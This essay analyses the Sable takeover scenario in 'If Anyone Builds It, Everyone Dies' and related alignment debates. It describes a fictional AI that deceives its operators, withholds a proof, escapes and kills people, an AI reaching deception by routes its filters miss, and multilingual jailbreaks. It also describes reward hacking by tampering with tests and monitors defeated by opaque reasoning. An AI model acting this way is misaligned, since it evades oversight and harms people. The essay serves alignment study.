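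Sable finds a partial solution in narrower systems. On page 144, it experiments with versions of itself that are smarter in particular fields while being "lobotomized so as to follow orders", and builds one for biomedicine. It also secretly replaces Sable-mini, a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release, with a version it has designed. This is awkward for the book's argument, because if an AI no smarter than Sable can build obedient specialists that outdo it in their fields, human engineers might be able to as well. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Sable understands its own design better than Galvanic does, or that companies want general systems because those are worth more.

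Over the following months, Sable gathers money and human helpers, sabotages rival AI developers, and causes a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity within six months. People come to depend on its copies for medical treatment, and robots take over the work of the dead. Three years after its training, Sable understands its own workings well enough to write a more intelligent version of itself with the same memories and preferences. The new version does the same, and this recursive self-improvement soon makes it a superintelligence.

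By then humanity has already lost control. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, says in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's authors arranged the plot this way to show that their case does not require an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve themselves faster and faster. Collier's review had treated a rapid takeoff as central to the story. In her reply to Harms, she agreed that her most extreme wording was inaccurate but maintained that the plot still needs a radical break between Sable and earlier AIs.

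The delay fits Soares's 2022 post, in which he said that the sharp left turn need not involve recursive self-improvement. But he imagined alignment failing just as the AI becomes able to threaten the world, whereas Sable's restraints fail during its first hour of mathematics, when it still has no internet access and cannot defeat anyone. It needs months, a specialist helper and a lot of human cooperation before it can.

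That leaves a long period in which Sable is already working against its makers and would lose if they understood what it was doing. Soares barely discusses such a period in his post. In the story, Sable gets through it by hiding what it is doing, so the outcome depends on nobody finding out as well as on its restraints failing. The table sets the main steps of the 2022 argument beside the events of the story.

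| Step in the 2022 argument | Moment in the Sable story |
|---|---|
| The weaker system passes its makers' tests | Galvanic trains its AIs not to escape and checks its safeguards on earlier models |
| The makers also take comfort from correct answers to moral questions | No counterpart on the first night |
| Many kinds of training teach the same useful habits | Games, deception exercises and hard problems all teach Sable to seek knowledge and use resources well |
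| Skills grow while no training corrects the AI's aims | Sable spends most of the night improving its thinking, and Galvanic trains it again only afterwards |
| Capabilities reach fields that give power over the world | Mostly later: biomedicine after months, molecular machines after three years |
| Restraints fail while useful habits survive | After about an hour the alarm stays silent and the restraints stop applying, but Sable still seeks knowledge |
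| The AI resists shutdown and deceives its operators | Sable holds back a proof and prepares later copies to follow its plan, mainly so that it can accomplish more |
| Rival AIs are too far behind to stop it | Only partly: Sable fears its rivals enough to sabotage them |
| No counterpart | Sable puts off improving itself because it might change its own goals |

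## Why the trained restraints stop working

Sable's trained restraints are still in its weights on its first night, and it does not attack them. They stop working because training attached them to Sable's old concepts, and Sable now uses new concepts to think about leaving its data centre.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with thunderstorms, in a passage that a LessWrong reader quoted to Collier. Suppose engineers train an alarm to go off at thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts. It might work for thoughts in both English and Spanish, because speakers of either language can think about gods. But it may fail once the thinker explains storms by electricity and air pressure, because thoughts about storms then no longer involve gods.

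A very simple alarm shows how this could happen inside a neural network. The network represents each thought as a list of numbers. The alarm multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and goes off if the total is above 5. Suppose there are three numbers, and the alarm's weights are 2, 1 and 0. An early thought about escaping might be (3, 1, 0), and a later thought about the same plan, in better concepts, might be (0, 1, 4):

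early thought: 2×3 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 7, so the alarm goes off

later thought: 2×0 + 1×1 + 0×4 = 1, so it stays silent

In an alarm like this, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the matching number in the training example. If the third number was zero in every example, the third weight stayed at its starting value of zero. Engineers could easily correct the weight with a few examples of the later thoughts, but the AI had no such thoughts while they were testing it.

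The book's second illustration is a real case. In late 2022, companies trained their chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, asking in Portuguese still helped users get around this training. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training a model not to talk about something doesn't remove what the model knows about it.

The two illustrations don't quite fit together. In the thunderstorm example, changing the language is the easy case, which the alarm might survive, but in the drug recipe example it is enough to weaken the restraint. A possible reply is that training which fails the easy case will surely fail the hard one. But while a company can fix the easy case by translating its training examples into Portuguese, it can't translate them into concepts that nobody has thought of yet.

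The alarm also differs from Sable's own reluctance to escape because an alarm outside the model only matches patterns, while Sable understands both its old concepts and its new ones. A nurse who has promised not to give a patient alcohol knows the promise still applies when the bottle says "ethanol". Sable could likewise apply its restraint to the new concepts if it cared about the restraint's purpose. The book's mechanism therefore works only if training gave Sable a habit attached to certain thoughts rather than a real wish to stay where its operators put it.

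### Deception without a deceptive thought

Soares had described a similar failure in his March 2023 post *Deep Deceptiveness*. Researchers at large AI companies had suggested to him that just training an AI not to be deceptive had a decent chance of working. He answered with a story about an AI that develops something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell and sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deceptive behaviour, and it has acquired internal mechanisms that stop deceptive thinking in its first steps.

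The AI notices that longer instructions lead to longer delays. The delays happen because the operators check long instructions and often discard them. But the developers, following an older proposal for making AIs accept interruption, don't let the AI remember the times when people stopped it, so it remembers only the growing delays. Extending the pattern, it estimates a more than 1 percent chance that its next message will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. Its training has made it careful about accidents on that scale, so it investigates.

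The investigation keeps stalling because the AI's internal mechanisms cut off thoughts about the operators' checks, which count as the beginnings of deception. Another part of the AI, which keeps its thinking running, treats the stalling as an ordinary fault. It tries translating the problem into an abstract form and solving it there, a method that has worked elsewhere. The form is a network of points and weighted links that the AI also uses for strategy games and for routing data. The operators become points in the network, and the AI finds a solution that attracts less checking. The mechanisms against deception have never operated on such networks, and extending them there might make the AI worse at games or routing data.

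Developers would normally want every step in this story, including the caution about accidents and the habit of looking at a stuck problem from another angle. Soares therefore argues that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. For most objectives an AI might have, it is a fact about the world that deceiving the operators would help, and a general problem-solver is good at exploiting useful facts. Training can remove the thoughts that lead most directly to deception, but it doesn't change that fact, and the AI may arrive at deception by another route.

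The AI then translates the solution back into ordinary terms and finds, to its surprise, that it already had all the knowledge it needed. It concludes that something must be stopping it from thinking certain thoughts, and it starts to fix that too. It does this because the restraint looks to it like a bug, not because it wants to be free.

*Thoughts on Solving Deep Deception*, a follow-up on the AI Alignment Forum, describes an experiment in which organisms misled their overseer without any thinking. They had an incentive to replicate, and his checks did not reliably track what he cared about. The follow-up attributes the deception more to the environment and the overseer than to the organisms. The overseer eventually solved the problem by watching for the specific thing he didn't want and stopping it whenever it began. That is mildly encouraging, because he didn't need to understand how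 the organisms misled him, but he did need to know what to watch for, and he could safely let it begin.

Soares calls his own story unlikely, implausible and overly specific. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AIs report honestly what they know, read a draft and asked why the AI's easiest way around its blocked thoughts would be a translation into networks "instead of something far more mundane". Soares agreed it was a fine question. A footnote to the post gives a simpler example, in which the AI decides that it isn't clever enough for a task and writes another AI to do it. It doesn't copy over the parts of itself that block deception, and those parts don't react because leaving something out is not a deceptive act.

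Soares's more general defence is that an AI needs some set of mental tools to do difficult work, and that any such set can combine in ways its makers didn't foresee. This is plausible, but it doesn't address how often harmful combinations would arise or whether people would catch the early ones. He does explain why the first might come without warning. An AI can develop a method slowly, in thousands of small steps on harmless problems, and then apply it to deceiving people. Even so, the operators of a biology laboratory would usually survive an AI's first deception and have a chance to respond.

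Soares sees two solutions. Developers could build an AI that wouldn't benefit from deceiving its operators, so that it would correctly decide against deception however hard it thought about the question. Or they could make sure that the AI never combines its thoughts in a way that reveals the advantage of deception. He thinks most people who expect honesty training to work are relying on the second solution without realizing how much they would have to understand about the AI's mind. He imagines that this solution would involve, among other things, the AI alerting its operators whenever a clever new combination of thoughts sharply raises its expected success, and many specialists in AI psychology reviewing each combination.

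### Restraints that lose and restraints that never apply

In his 2022 post, Soares expected instrumental goals such as survival to override restraints. In the later post *Deep Deceptiveness*, the restraint stops every deceptive thought it detects, but it fails because the AI reaches the same result through thoughts the restraint doesn't detect. The alarm that stays silent in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is closer to the failure in *Deep Deceptiveness*.

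Why a restraint fails affects how developers should test an AI. If other reasons outweigh the restraint, developers can measure its strength by offering the AI larger and larger benefits for breaking it, and can train it harder if it is weak. But if the restraint stops applying when the AI thinks about a temptation differently, the AI could resist every temptation in the test and still go wrong later. Training the same habit harder wouldn't help, so developers would have to vary the form of the temptation instead of its size.

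In his reply to Collier, Max Harms suggests another reason why tests on weaker systems can mislead. An AI with no realistic chance of taking over the world may not think about doing so, because such thoughts are useless to it. Its good behaviour would then not depend on its restraints, so the restraints would remain untested. Harms presents this as a possibility, and says it is hard to call whether the first really dangerous AI will resemble current models.

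The Sable story needs both kinds of failure. An AI whose restraints no longer apply would just carry on with its mathematics unless it had something to gain from escaping. In the book, Sable gains the ability to accomplish more. Its goals don't have to change in this part of the story, because the new concepts remove an obstacle to pursuing the goals it already had.

### How to tell a deep solution from a shallow one

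The book describes the general pattern as "deep capabilities" winning an "inevitable clash with shallow tricks". Collier considers this an empty rhetorical move. Safeguards labeled shallow will of course lose to abilities labeled deep, but she calls the labeling "just a decision about how to use adjectives". She thinks whether a particular AI can get around a particular safeguard depends on the details of both. She also asks what a deep solution would involve and how anyone could tell they had one.

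This is a fair criticism of the book's wording. "Shallow" can easily come to mean "the kind of safeguard that fails", and then the claim that shallow safeguards fail is true only by definition. The word is useful only if it describes something developers could check before the failure.

The reader who had quoted the thunderstorm passage gave two answers. One was that AIs have repeatedly surprised people by getting around safeguards, despite years of work by many very capable researchers. Collier replied that supervision has often worked too. In most of the important failures she could think of, companies later fixed the problem, had bad incentives, or could have fixed it with a little work. Another commenter said companies had known about reward hacking before releasing several models but couldn't fix it in time. In reward hacking, a model cheats to get a high score, for example by tampering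 with the tests for its own code. Collier thought companies could have fixed it if they had made it a priority. These past failures don't settle the disagreement, since both sides can explain most of them.

The reader's other answer is better because it explains why supervision is hard. A weaker system can't easily supervise the thoughts of a smarter one whose concepts keep changing. The reader compared this to research on eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, which aims to get an AI to report what it knows even where people can't check the answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give some idea of how hard this was at the start of 2022. The center received 197 proposals in two months and awarded 32 prizes, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The reader added that developers could force an AI to think in human concepts, but expected this to reduce its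 capabilities so much that they probably wouldn't.

A different commenter thought that the problem would arise even for an AI that reasons only in English. For example, a humourless overseer could monitor an earnest model well until the model learned sarcasm. The overseer could still read every word but would no longer understand what the model meant. The commenter also pointed out that a change could scramble an AI's reasoning enough to defeat the overseer without making the AI any more capable.

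This last point makes restraints more likely to fail, but it also complicates the 2022 argument. If an ordinary update can defeat an overseer, restraints don't have to fail when capabilities leap forward. Some would fail earlier, in systems too weak to do much damage, and developers could learn from those failures. Soares's prediction that the leap and the failure happen "in the same stroke" would then hold only for restraints that had survived until the leap.

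The mechanism also suggests an answer to Collier's question, though nobody in the exchange put it this way. A restraint is shallow, rather than deep, to the extent that it weakens when the same thought takes a different form. Developers can measure this by training a restraint in one form and testing how much of it remains in another form that the model understands equally well. If the restraint weakens less as models become more capable, Collier has good reason for her doubts, and if it weakens more, Yudkowsky and Soares have evidence for their pattern.

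### Restraints in other languages

Human languages allow a version of this test. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng and colleagues (2023) translated harmful requests into nine languages and gave them to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training text, such as Bengali and Swahili, as in languages with a lot of it. This broadly fits the book's Portuguese example, although Portuguese has a relatively large amount of training text, so restraints should carry over to it fairly well.

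Trained restraints sometimes carry over very well. In *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained several multilingual models to prefer harmless text to toxic text, using only English examples. In one of them, a small model called mGPT, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8 percent to 3.9 percent across 17 languages. Li, Yong and Bach could predict how well the training would transfer to a language from how well the model matched English sentences with their translations, which reflects how similarly it represented the two languages.

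Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, studied 14 languages and found that models use much the same internal signal to refuse in all of them. They concluded that refusals fail in some languages because the models' internal representations separate harmful requests less clearly from harmless ones, so the signal doesn't come on when it should.

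That is quite close to the mechanism in the Sable story, where the restraint is still there but isn't triggered by the subject it was trained to cover. However, these models' restraints are weakest in the languages they understand worst, so better understanding should strengthen them, whereas Sable's restraints fail in the concepts it understands best. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that translation keeps the concepts the same, so these experiments test only a change of language, such as English to Spanish, and not a change of concepts, such as explaining the weather by air pressure instead of gods. A closer test would be to teach a model a new theory of some subject after its safety training, then check whether it still refused the same requests when it reasoned with that theory.

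### Words or vectors

How much an overseer can see also depends on whether the AI reasons in words. In the book, AI companies act on "discoveries in late 2024" that models gain capability by reasoning in vectors. This probably refers to *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, a December 2024 paper in which Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to reason this way.

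The model did better with vectors than with words on logic puzzles that require planning several steps ahead (97.0 percent correct versus 77.5 percent), but worse on school mathematics problems (34.1 percent versus 42.9 percent). The experiment showed that latent reasoning can sometimes help, but not that a company would fall behind without it.

The leading models seem not to reason in raw vectors so far. In 2026 AI in Context included this, along with parallel scaling, among the abilities that the most powerful models still lacked. This is weaker evidence than a technical report from a laboratory would be, because AI in Context is a group of film-makers and companies publish little about how their best models are built. If AI in Context is right, Galvanic's engineers can see much less of their model's reasoning than real engineers can.

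Reasoning in words does not completely prevent the drift that the second commenter described. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that OpenAI's model o3 used words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" oddly in its written reasoning, sometimes repeating them for no obvious reason. Safety training may have caused much of the repetition. Examples from before that training look less garbled, but they already contain new terms that take on new meanings.

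This falls far short of Sable's new science of thinking. Most of o3's reasoning remained readable, and the strange words stood out to people. An overseer that reads words can at least flag a passage it doesn't understand for a person to check. This is harder with vectors, because they all look equally strange to a person, and an alarm like the one with three weights gives a new kind of dangerous thought the same low score as a harmless one.

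## What long reflection does to the AI's goals

Sable's restraints stop applying about an hour into its first night, leaving it fifteen more hours to think without them. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in the supplement that an AI's reflection could undo its makers' progress in an afternoon, so fifteen hours seems long enough for that to happen. But "revising its goals" can mean three things, and the story does not show all of them.

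The mildest effect is release, in which the AI loses a restraint and acts on goals it already had. For example, a clerk who wins the lottery and moves to the coast to paint may have wanted to do that for twenty years but needed the job.

In settlement, an AI with conflicting drives works out which of them takes priority. Raymond Arnold (2025), in *Early stage goal-directedness*, compares this to a person who wants ice cream but also wants to lose weight, feel respectable and have fun. That person somehow decides whether to eat the ice cream today, and could decide either way.

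In replacement, the AI stops wanting something it wanted for its own sake and wants something else instead. Yudkowsky and Soares give a human example in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another entry in the supplement. Some people who saw no reason to care about slavery, because the enslaved were not of their tribe, came to think that it mattered. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a change in whom those people ultimately cared about, rather than a change of strategy.

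The difference matters to anyone who examines an AI in advance. Someone who could see its goals perfectly could predict a release. Before a settlement, they would see the competing drives but perhaps not which one would prevail, and before a replacement they might see nothing unusual.

### What Sable's night shows

Chapter 7 mostly depicts Sable becoming free to pursue preferences it already has. In SuperSummary's account, once Sable's inhibitions weaken, it compares several strategies for getting more of what it wants. The supplement's one-line answer to why Sable ends up thinking as it does is consistent with this, because it refers to unintended preferences that an AI is liable to have and doesn't mention any that it acquires by thinking. In another entry, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares trace such preferences to training, which refines shallow rules of thumb into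 a messy way of steering. On this account, an AI can end up with these preferences even if nobody asks it for anything evil or foolish and it doesn't resent what they ask.

The chapter also leaves some room for settlement. SuperSummary's retelling never names a final goal for Sable, so readers can't compare its goals at midnight with its goals in the morning. The best clue is that Sable withholds a proof. An AI that cared only about that night's problems would have handed it in, but one that wanted to solve as many problems as possible over many years might withhold it if the attention would put the rest at risk. Withholding the proof therefore shows that Sable is looking beyond its assignment, but it could have had that longer view all along.

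Nothing in the chapter requires Sable's values to be replaced. Sable is the character most concerned with keeping its values fixed, and it later puts off making itself smarter for three years to avoid replacing them. This is nearly the opposite of a story about an AI whose values change overnight, which is how some readers may remember it.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Sable's caution follows from a standard idea in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Utility measures how much an agent likes an outcome, and expected utility measures how much utility an action would bring on average. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, learning that the shop has run out of orange juice lowers the expected utility of going there, but it shouldn't change how much anyone likes orange juice. A simple agent that chooses by expected utility revises its plans as it learns, but has no reason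 to change what it ultimately wants.

They apply this to an AI that likes baking cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If the AI keeps making wrong predictions about biology experiments, it will want to fix that, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. When it examines its fondness for giant cheesecakes, it finds nothing to fix, because the fondness leads to giant cheesecakes, which are excellent by its own standard.

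Soares had made the same point about people in a footnote to his 2022 post. Clever people are eager to have more accurate beliefs, he wrote, but they don't want to replace their pleasures with a calculation about genes. They aren't tempted, for example, to rewire their brains to stop enjoying good meals and eat only as much as reproduction requires. He expected other minds to behave similarly by default.

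Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI keeps only the traits it endorses, so reflection could undo good values in an afternoon even if goals protect themselves. Their example is curiosity, which they describe as a rough substitute for calculating how valuable a piece of information would be. A person who is fond of being curious will keep the trait, but an AI with the impulse and no fondness for it could notice that an explicit calculation works better and remove the impulse. They expect any kindness an AI has picked up to be at similar risk, because they see no reason for the AI to endorse the parts of itself that its makers like.

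The same reasoning must also explain Sable's reluctance to escape. Training gave Sable both this reluctance and its appetite for knowledge, yet Sable lets the reluctance lapse and later guards its other preferences for three years. The difference makes sense if Sable never endorsed the reluctance, but that is an assumption about what training produced, and it doesn't follow from the theory of self-protecting goals. The theory predicts that if Sable had endorsed staying where its operators put it, it would have noticed its restraints stop working and tried to restore them.

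People don't fit the theory very well either, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. Someone who drives to the same shop a hundred times may grow fond of the road and miss it after moving away. A comment on the LessWrong post *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* discusses hunger strikers, whose goals originally came from drives that kept them alive, but who reasoned their way to a goal that conflicts with those drives. The commenter thinks agents built on language models could do the same, because they act partly on goals they have stated in words, and these can be largely inconsistent with the goals implicit in their weights.

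A series of small changes can also alter an agent in ways it would have refused if they had come in one step. In their entry on AIs that fix their own flaws, Yudkowsky and Soares describe drug addiction as a spiral in which each change to a person makes the next more likely, until the person is no longer willing or able to turn back. Sable refuses to let gradient descent change it because it can't control the outcome. It doesn't distrust its own thinking in the same way, though fifteen hours of thinking might also change it a great deal, with its approval at every step.

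### Two stages, and a pump

Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, divides the process into two stages. He uses Sable as his example and says his reading may differ from what Yudkowsky and Soares intended.

In the first stage, Sable thinks very fast but isn't especially wise or introspective. It makes a reasonable attempt to follow instructions, with a mixture of habits from training that include not disobeying or escaping, and trying new strategies when the current one isn't working. With more computing power, it could solve more of its assigned problems. Because its obedience is imperfect, the habit of trying new strategies sometimes overrides it, and Sable goes after resources that its makers didn't mean it to have. It doesn't need a goal of its own to do this, since it is still trying to solve the problems it was given.

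The second stage comes when Sable has the time and resources to examine itself. It notices that some of its goals are in tension, that it is "dutch-booking itself" until it resolves them, and that it disagrees with the safeguards around it. Arnold thinks some of this probably happens on the first night. Sable has stumbled into its new language more or less at random, and it keeps asking what its goal is because the question is useful. Its answers can now go further before anything shuts them down. Sable may seek power and security before or after it settles its goals, but Arnold thinks it most likely does both at once.

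A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The usual example for preferences is the money pump. Suppose an AI has 1,000 hours of computing time and can spend them working on proofs, studying new methods, or reviewing its past work with its operators. Training has given it three drives, which rank these plans differently.

| Drive | Best plan | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
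| Finish the task | Proofs | Study | Review |
| Learn | Study | Review | Proofs |
| Obey | Review | Proofs | Study |

The AI compares two plans at a time and prefers the one that at least two drives favour. It therefore prefers proofs to study, study to review, and review to proofs. These preferences form a cycle, even though each drive is consistent on its own.

Now suppose that changing plans uses up 10 hours, and that the AI always thinks a better plan is worth the price. It starts on proofs, pays to switch to review, pays to switch to study, and pays again to return to proofs:

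1,000 − 3 × 10 = 970 hours

The AI is back where it started, with 30 hours gone. If it continues, after 33 such rounds it will have 10 hours left and will have done no work. Nobody has to trick it, because it runs the money pump on itself.

An AI that notices the loss has a reason to break the circle, and it can do so by reversing any one of its three preferences. Preferring proofs to review would rank proofs first, and preferring study to proofs would rank study first. Preferring review to study would rank review first, and the AI would take its work to its operators. Each reversal stops the loss completely, so the money pump gives the AI no reason to prefer one over another, and the result depends on which drive or accident settles the choice.

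The AI may not have to resolve its circular preferences. It could refuse to spend time switching back to a plan it has already abandoned. It would then stop after two switches, having lost 20 hours. In the exchange that led to Arnold's post, a sceptic complained that Arnold was treating three things as one: improving one's thinking, behaving more optimally, and merging one's drives into a single goal. Arnold had already said there that coherence could come much later. He doesn't need coherence to explain why an AI first acts against its makers, because persistence is enough.

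The first stage therefore has better support than the second, though it too depends on persistence beating obedience.

 

### Whether research requires such reflection

In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined another reason to expect reflection. The piece summarizes a long exchange that began when Soares commented on Karnofsky's drafts in late 2022, and Soares reviewed the whole text. Karnofsky remained unconvinced, but he found the argument "a lot more reasonable" than arguments from coherence theorems, such as the money pump.

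He proposed a training method that he considered among the safer ones. It starts with a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He assumes that learning to predict text has made this model capable of first-rate alignment research. Around ten episodes of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, then train it to act exactly like one researcher, Alice. Both men agree that a perfect imitation of her would be safe, but they disagree about whether an imperfect one would be safe once its research takes it far beyond its training.

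Soares expects the model to predict Alice at first from shallow patterns, such as her habit of examining another neuron when she has finished with one. Those patterns are no longer enough once she has decoded a great many neurons and her plan doesn't tell her what to do next. Alice then asks herself what she is trying to achieve and why. A model that can't do the same will wander aimlessly, perhaps decoding the first neuron again. Learning to do it means learning to reflect on its own aims, and the model will go on reflecting where it has no example of Alice to correct it. Soares thinks adjusting a research plan to suit one's larger goals is hard to separate from adjusting the goals themselves.

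He means that the AI develops new concepts and starts "thinking in qualitatively new ways", not that it rewrites its own code. That is a fair description of Sable's first hour.

He also expects the AI to correct errors in one kind of learning but not the other. An AI that is bad at gaining power or keeping its options open can notice that it has little of either, and improve. If its aversion to terrible acts is faulty, nothing similar corrects it. Alice's past conduct is a poor guide to whether such an aversion is sound, because even someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips wouldn't murder strangers for their money, since that would be a bad plan for that goal too.

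Soares put his confidence at about 85 percent. Karnofsky thought that someone who had studied the question in far more detail might reach about 70 percent. When Karnofsky asked where the confidence came from, Soares described an imaginary game in which one player proposes ways for the AI to go wrong and the other proposes training data that would have prevented them. Soares expected to win. He suspected that this answer was frustrating, and it is, because nobody else can check the result of an imaginary game.

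Karnofsky's reasons are almost as hard to check. He thinks a realistic amount of training might stop an AI from doing egregiously awful things, and that a system could do excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and not very reflective. He relies partly on his sense of how creative work happens, and partly on machine learning researchers who, as far as he can tell, understand Soares's intuition and reject it. One commenter added that top scientists don't seem to have gone mad or done a huge amount of philosophy.

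Another commenter had spent several weeks of their own research trying to show that certain probability distributions must take a particular form. They became convinced that this was false, and the key step was then to ask why they had wanted the result. This supports Soares's view that research involves such questions. But the researcher was questioning a subgoal, much like a shopper who finds the juice shelf empty and reconsiders the trip. Soares's argument requires the questioning to continue up to the final goal and change it.

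Sable's assignment seems less likely than Alice's to push an AI that far. The Riemann hypothesis states exactly what must be proved, so an AI can work on it for a long time without asking why anyone wants a proof. But Sable spends most of the night working on how to think, which has no such end point.

Karnofsky suggested that Soares should move toward his view if an AI trained by roughly the methods of 2023 were the top contributor to an alignment paper about as good as the 20th percentile of a list Karnofsky gave. The AI would also have to still seem silly in important ways or show few signs of reconciling conflicting goals, and its work would have to show that it could push past the research frontier rather than succeed by a trick. Karnofsky would move toward Soares's view if such papers were noticeably lacking when AIs were often lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper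 in *Science* or *Nature*. Soares was less hopeful about getting a clear signal, since he considers much of what people call alignment research obviously hopeless.

### Where reflection might lead

A reader of Arnold's post questioned why reflection should give an AI strange goals. When people's ordinary rules fail or conflict, they ask what their goal is and usually fall back on a more reliable rule that takes more effort to apply. Training should encourage the same habit, because an AI that imitates people will learn it from them, and human graders who check the AI's reasoning will reward it for resolving conflicts sensibly.

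Arnold answered that hard problems need surprising solutions. If brute force would take a billion units of computing and the AI has a million, it must either find more computing or invent a new way of thinking. The reader pointed out that the question had been about the AI's goals, not its methods. Arnold conceded this. He had wanted to explain why an AI would consider escape, and had taken its strange final goals for granted. He agreed that researchers could make informed guesses about which drives would emerge, but he still expected the result to be "pretty surprising and weird" once an AI was powerful enough to move beyond the conditions it was trained in.

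As the reader acknowledged, when graders reward only results, the rule most likely to survive reflection may be to get a high score. An AI that falls back on that rule is predictable but not aligned. So the reader's objection weakens the claim that reflection leads to random goals more than the claim that it leads to bad ones.

After reflection, the AI might also endorse the character that training has given it. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant expected the motivations that developers reinforce to persist mostly unchanged in a superintelligence. A second disagreed, with the example of a good person who believes that goodness means serving God according to the Bible. This person grows wiser, stops believing in God, and concludes that goodness was always about caring for beings with feelings. The church would consider its training a failure, although the care it encouraged is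 intact. The first participant replied that developers hope to make the AI want to behave well for its own sake, so that this motivation doesn't depend on a belief the AI may later drop.

The believer's case is closest to settlement. The second participant denied that such a person had been misaligned all along, because care for others can develop in several directions. Another believer might lose the same faith and still decide that people are better off with a church. Someone who examined both believers beforehand could find the same care in each and fail to predict where either would end up.

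The outcome of reflection may also depend on whether others take part. A commenter in Arnold's original exchange argued that people rarely work out their values alone. Friends and communities bring some conflicts to the surface, suggest ways to resolve them, and react to the result. If AIs are similar, the controls around them might help shape their values and not just be an obstacle. Arnold agreed that this was a good point about people but doubted it would apply for long to AIs, which lack the social instincts behind it. In the story, Sable has nobody to disagree with it during its night of reflection, and its 200,000 chips share one set of memories.

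A commenter on Collier's review framed the general question in terms of basins of reflective stability. Goals are reflectively stable if an agent would keep them after examining them. A basin contains a system with such goals, along with all the systems that would end up like it after making one or more changes to themselves. The AI with three plans has three possible stable outcomes, one for each way of breaking its circle.

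This is more hopeful than Soares's 2022 picture, in which good reasoning is an attractor but good aims are not. Developers wouldn't have to get an AI's goals exactly right, as long as they started it anywhere in a good basin. The DeepMind team's hope that a sufficiently helpful model would ask for feedback in effect depends on such a basin existing and being fairly wide.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect small differences to decide the outcome. They know several people who trace their personal philosophy to one thought on one day, around the age of five, six or seven. These people doubt that the same thought would have come, or mattered as much, two days later. This is good evidence that reflection can be sensitive to accidents, but weak evidence about how wide a range of starting points leads to good values. Most children who have odd thoughts still grow up to be recognizably decent.

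### Long runs in real models

Experiments on current models test a more modest kind of goal change. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents a goal in their standing instructions, then pressured them to pursue competing goals. The best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent. Drift was correlated with a tendency to continue patterns already in the text, which grew as the text got longer.

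That is a different process from Sable's, because an agent that copies its recent behaviour has lost track of its goal rather than examined it and judged it inadequate.

A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), tested newer models in the same simulated stock-trading environment. They mostly resisted direct pressure, but many drifted when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Sable's plan is loosely parallel, since it relies on later copies carrying on what Sable began on the first night. But Sable works through training, while these models were only given a misleading record.

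Models can go wrong more dramatically over longer runs. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models manage a simulated vending machine business over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it failed because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in loops of irrelevant behaviour from which it rarely recovered. The failures didn't clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up.

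Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task repeatedly and divided the error into bias, which is how far the average answer lies from the right one, and variance, which is how much the answers scatter. Their measure of incoherence is the share of error that comes from scatter:

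incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 12 every time has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its incoherence is zero. A model that alternates between 8 and 12 is right on average but has a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 100 percent. Both models have an average squared error of 4.

Hägele and colleagues found that, across the tasks and leading models they tested, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some settings and less so in others. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

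These results count against a simple version of the Sable story, in which long reflection naturally produces a single-minded agent. They are weaker evidence against a model having a consistent bad goal beneath the noise. If squared bias stays at 4 while variance rises from 1 to 12, incoherence climbs from 20 to 75 percent, even though the model is as biased in the wrong direction as before. Arnold could also reply that he would expect scatter from an AI still in his first stage, which hasn't yet noticed the harm its conflicts do to it.

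Unlike Sable, the models in these experiments couldn't store what they learned in their weights, and their tasks rewarded them for doing a job rather than for examining their own values. To test for basins, researchers could train a model to hold two conflicting values, start many copies with slightly different first thoughts, and let each reason at length about which value should take priority. If nearly all the copies reached the same answer, developers might be able to predict the result of reflection from the starting point. Widely varying answers would suggest that a small early difference can change the result, as it did for the people who trace their philosophy to one childhood thought.

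## The comparison with human evolution

We can learn little from simulated trading and vending machines about what a large leap in general intelligence would do to an AI's goals. Soares thinks such a leap has happened once, in humans, and calls this the "central analogy" of his 2022 post.

Natural selection favoured those of our ape ancestors who passed on the most genes, through their own young or through relatives. Biologists call this success inclusive genetic fitness. The apes knew nothing about it. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their surroundings both habits led to more descendants. Humans eventually found out about genes, but Soares writes that they "invent condoms" rather than starting to eat and have sex purely to spread their genes.

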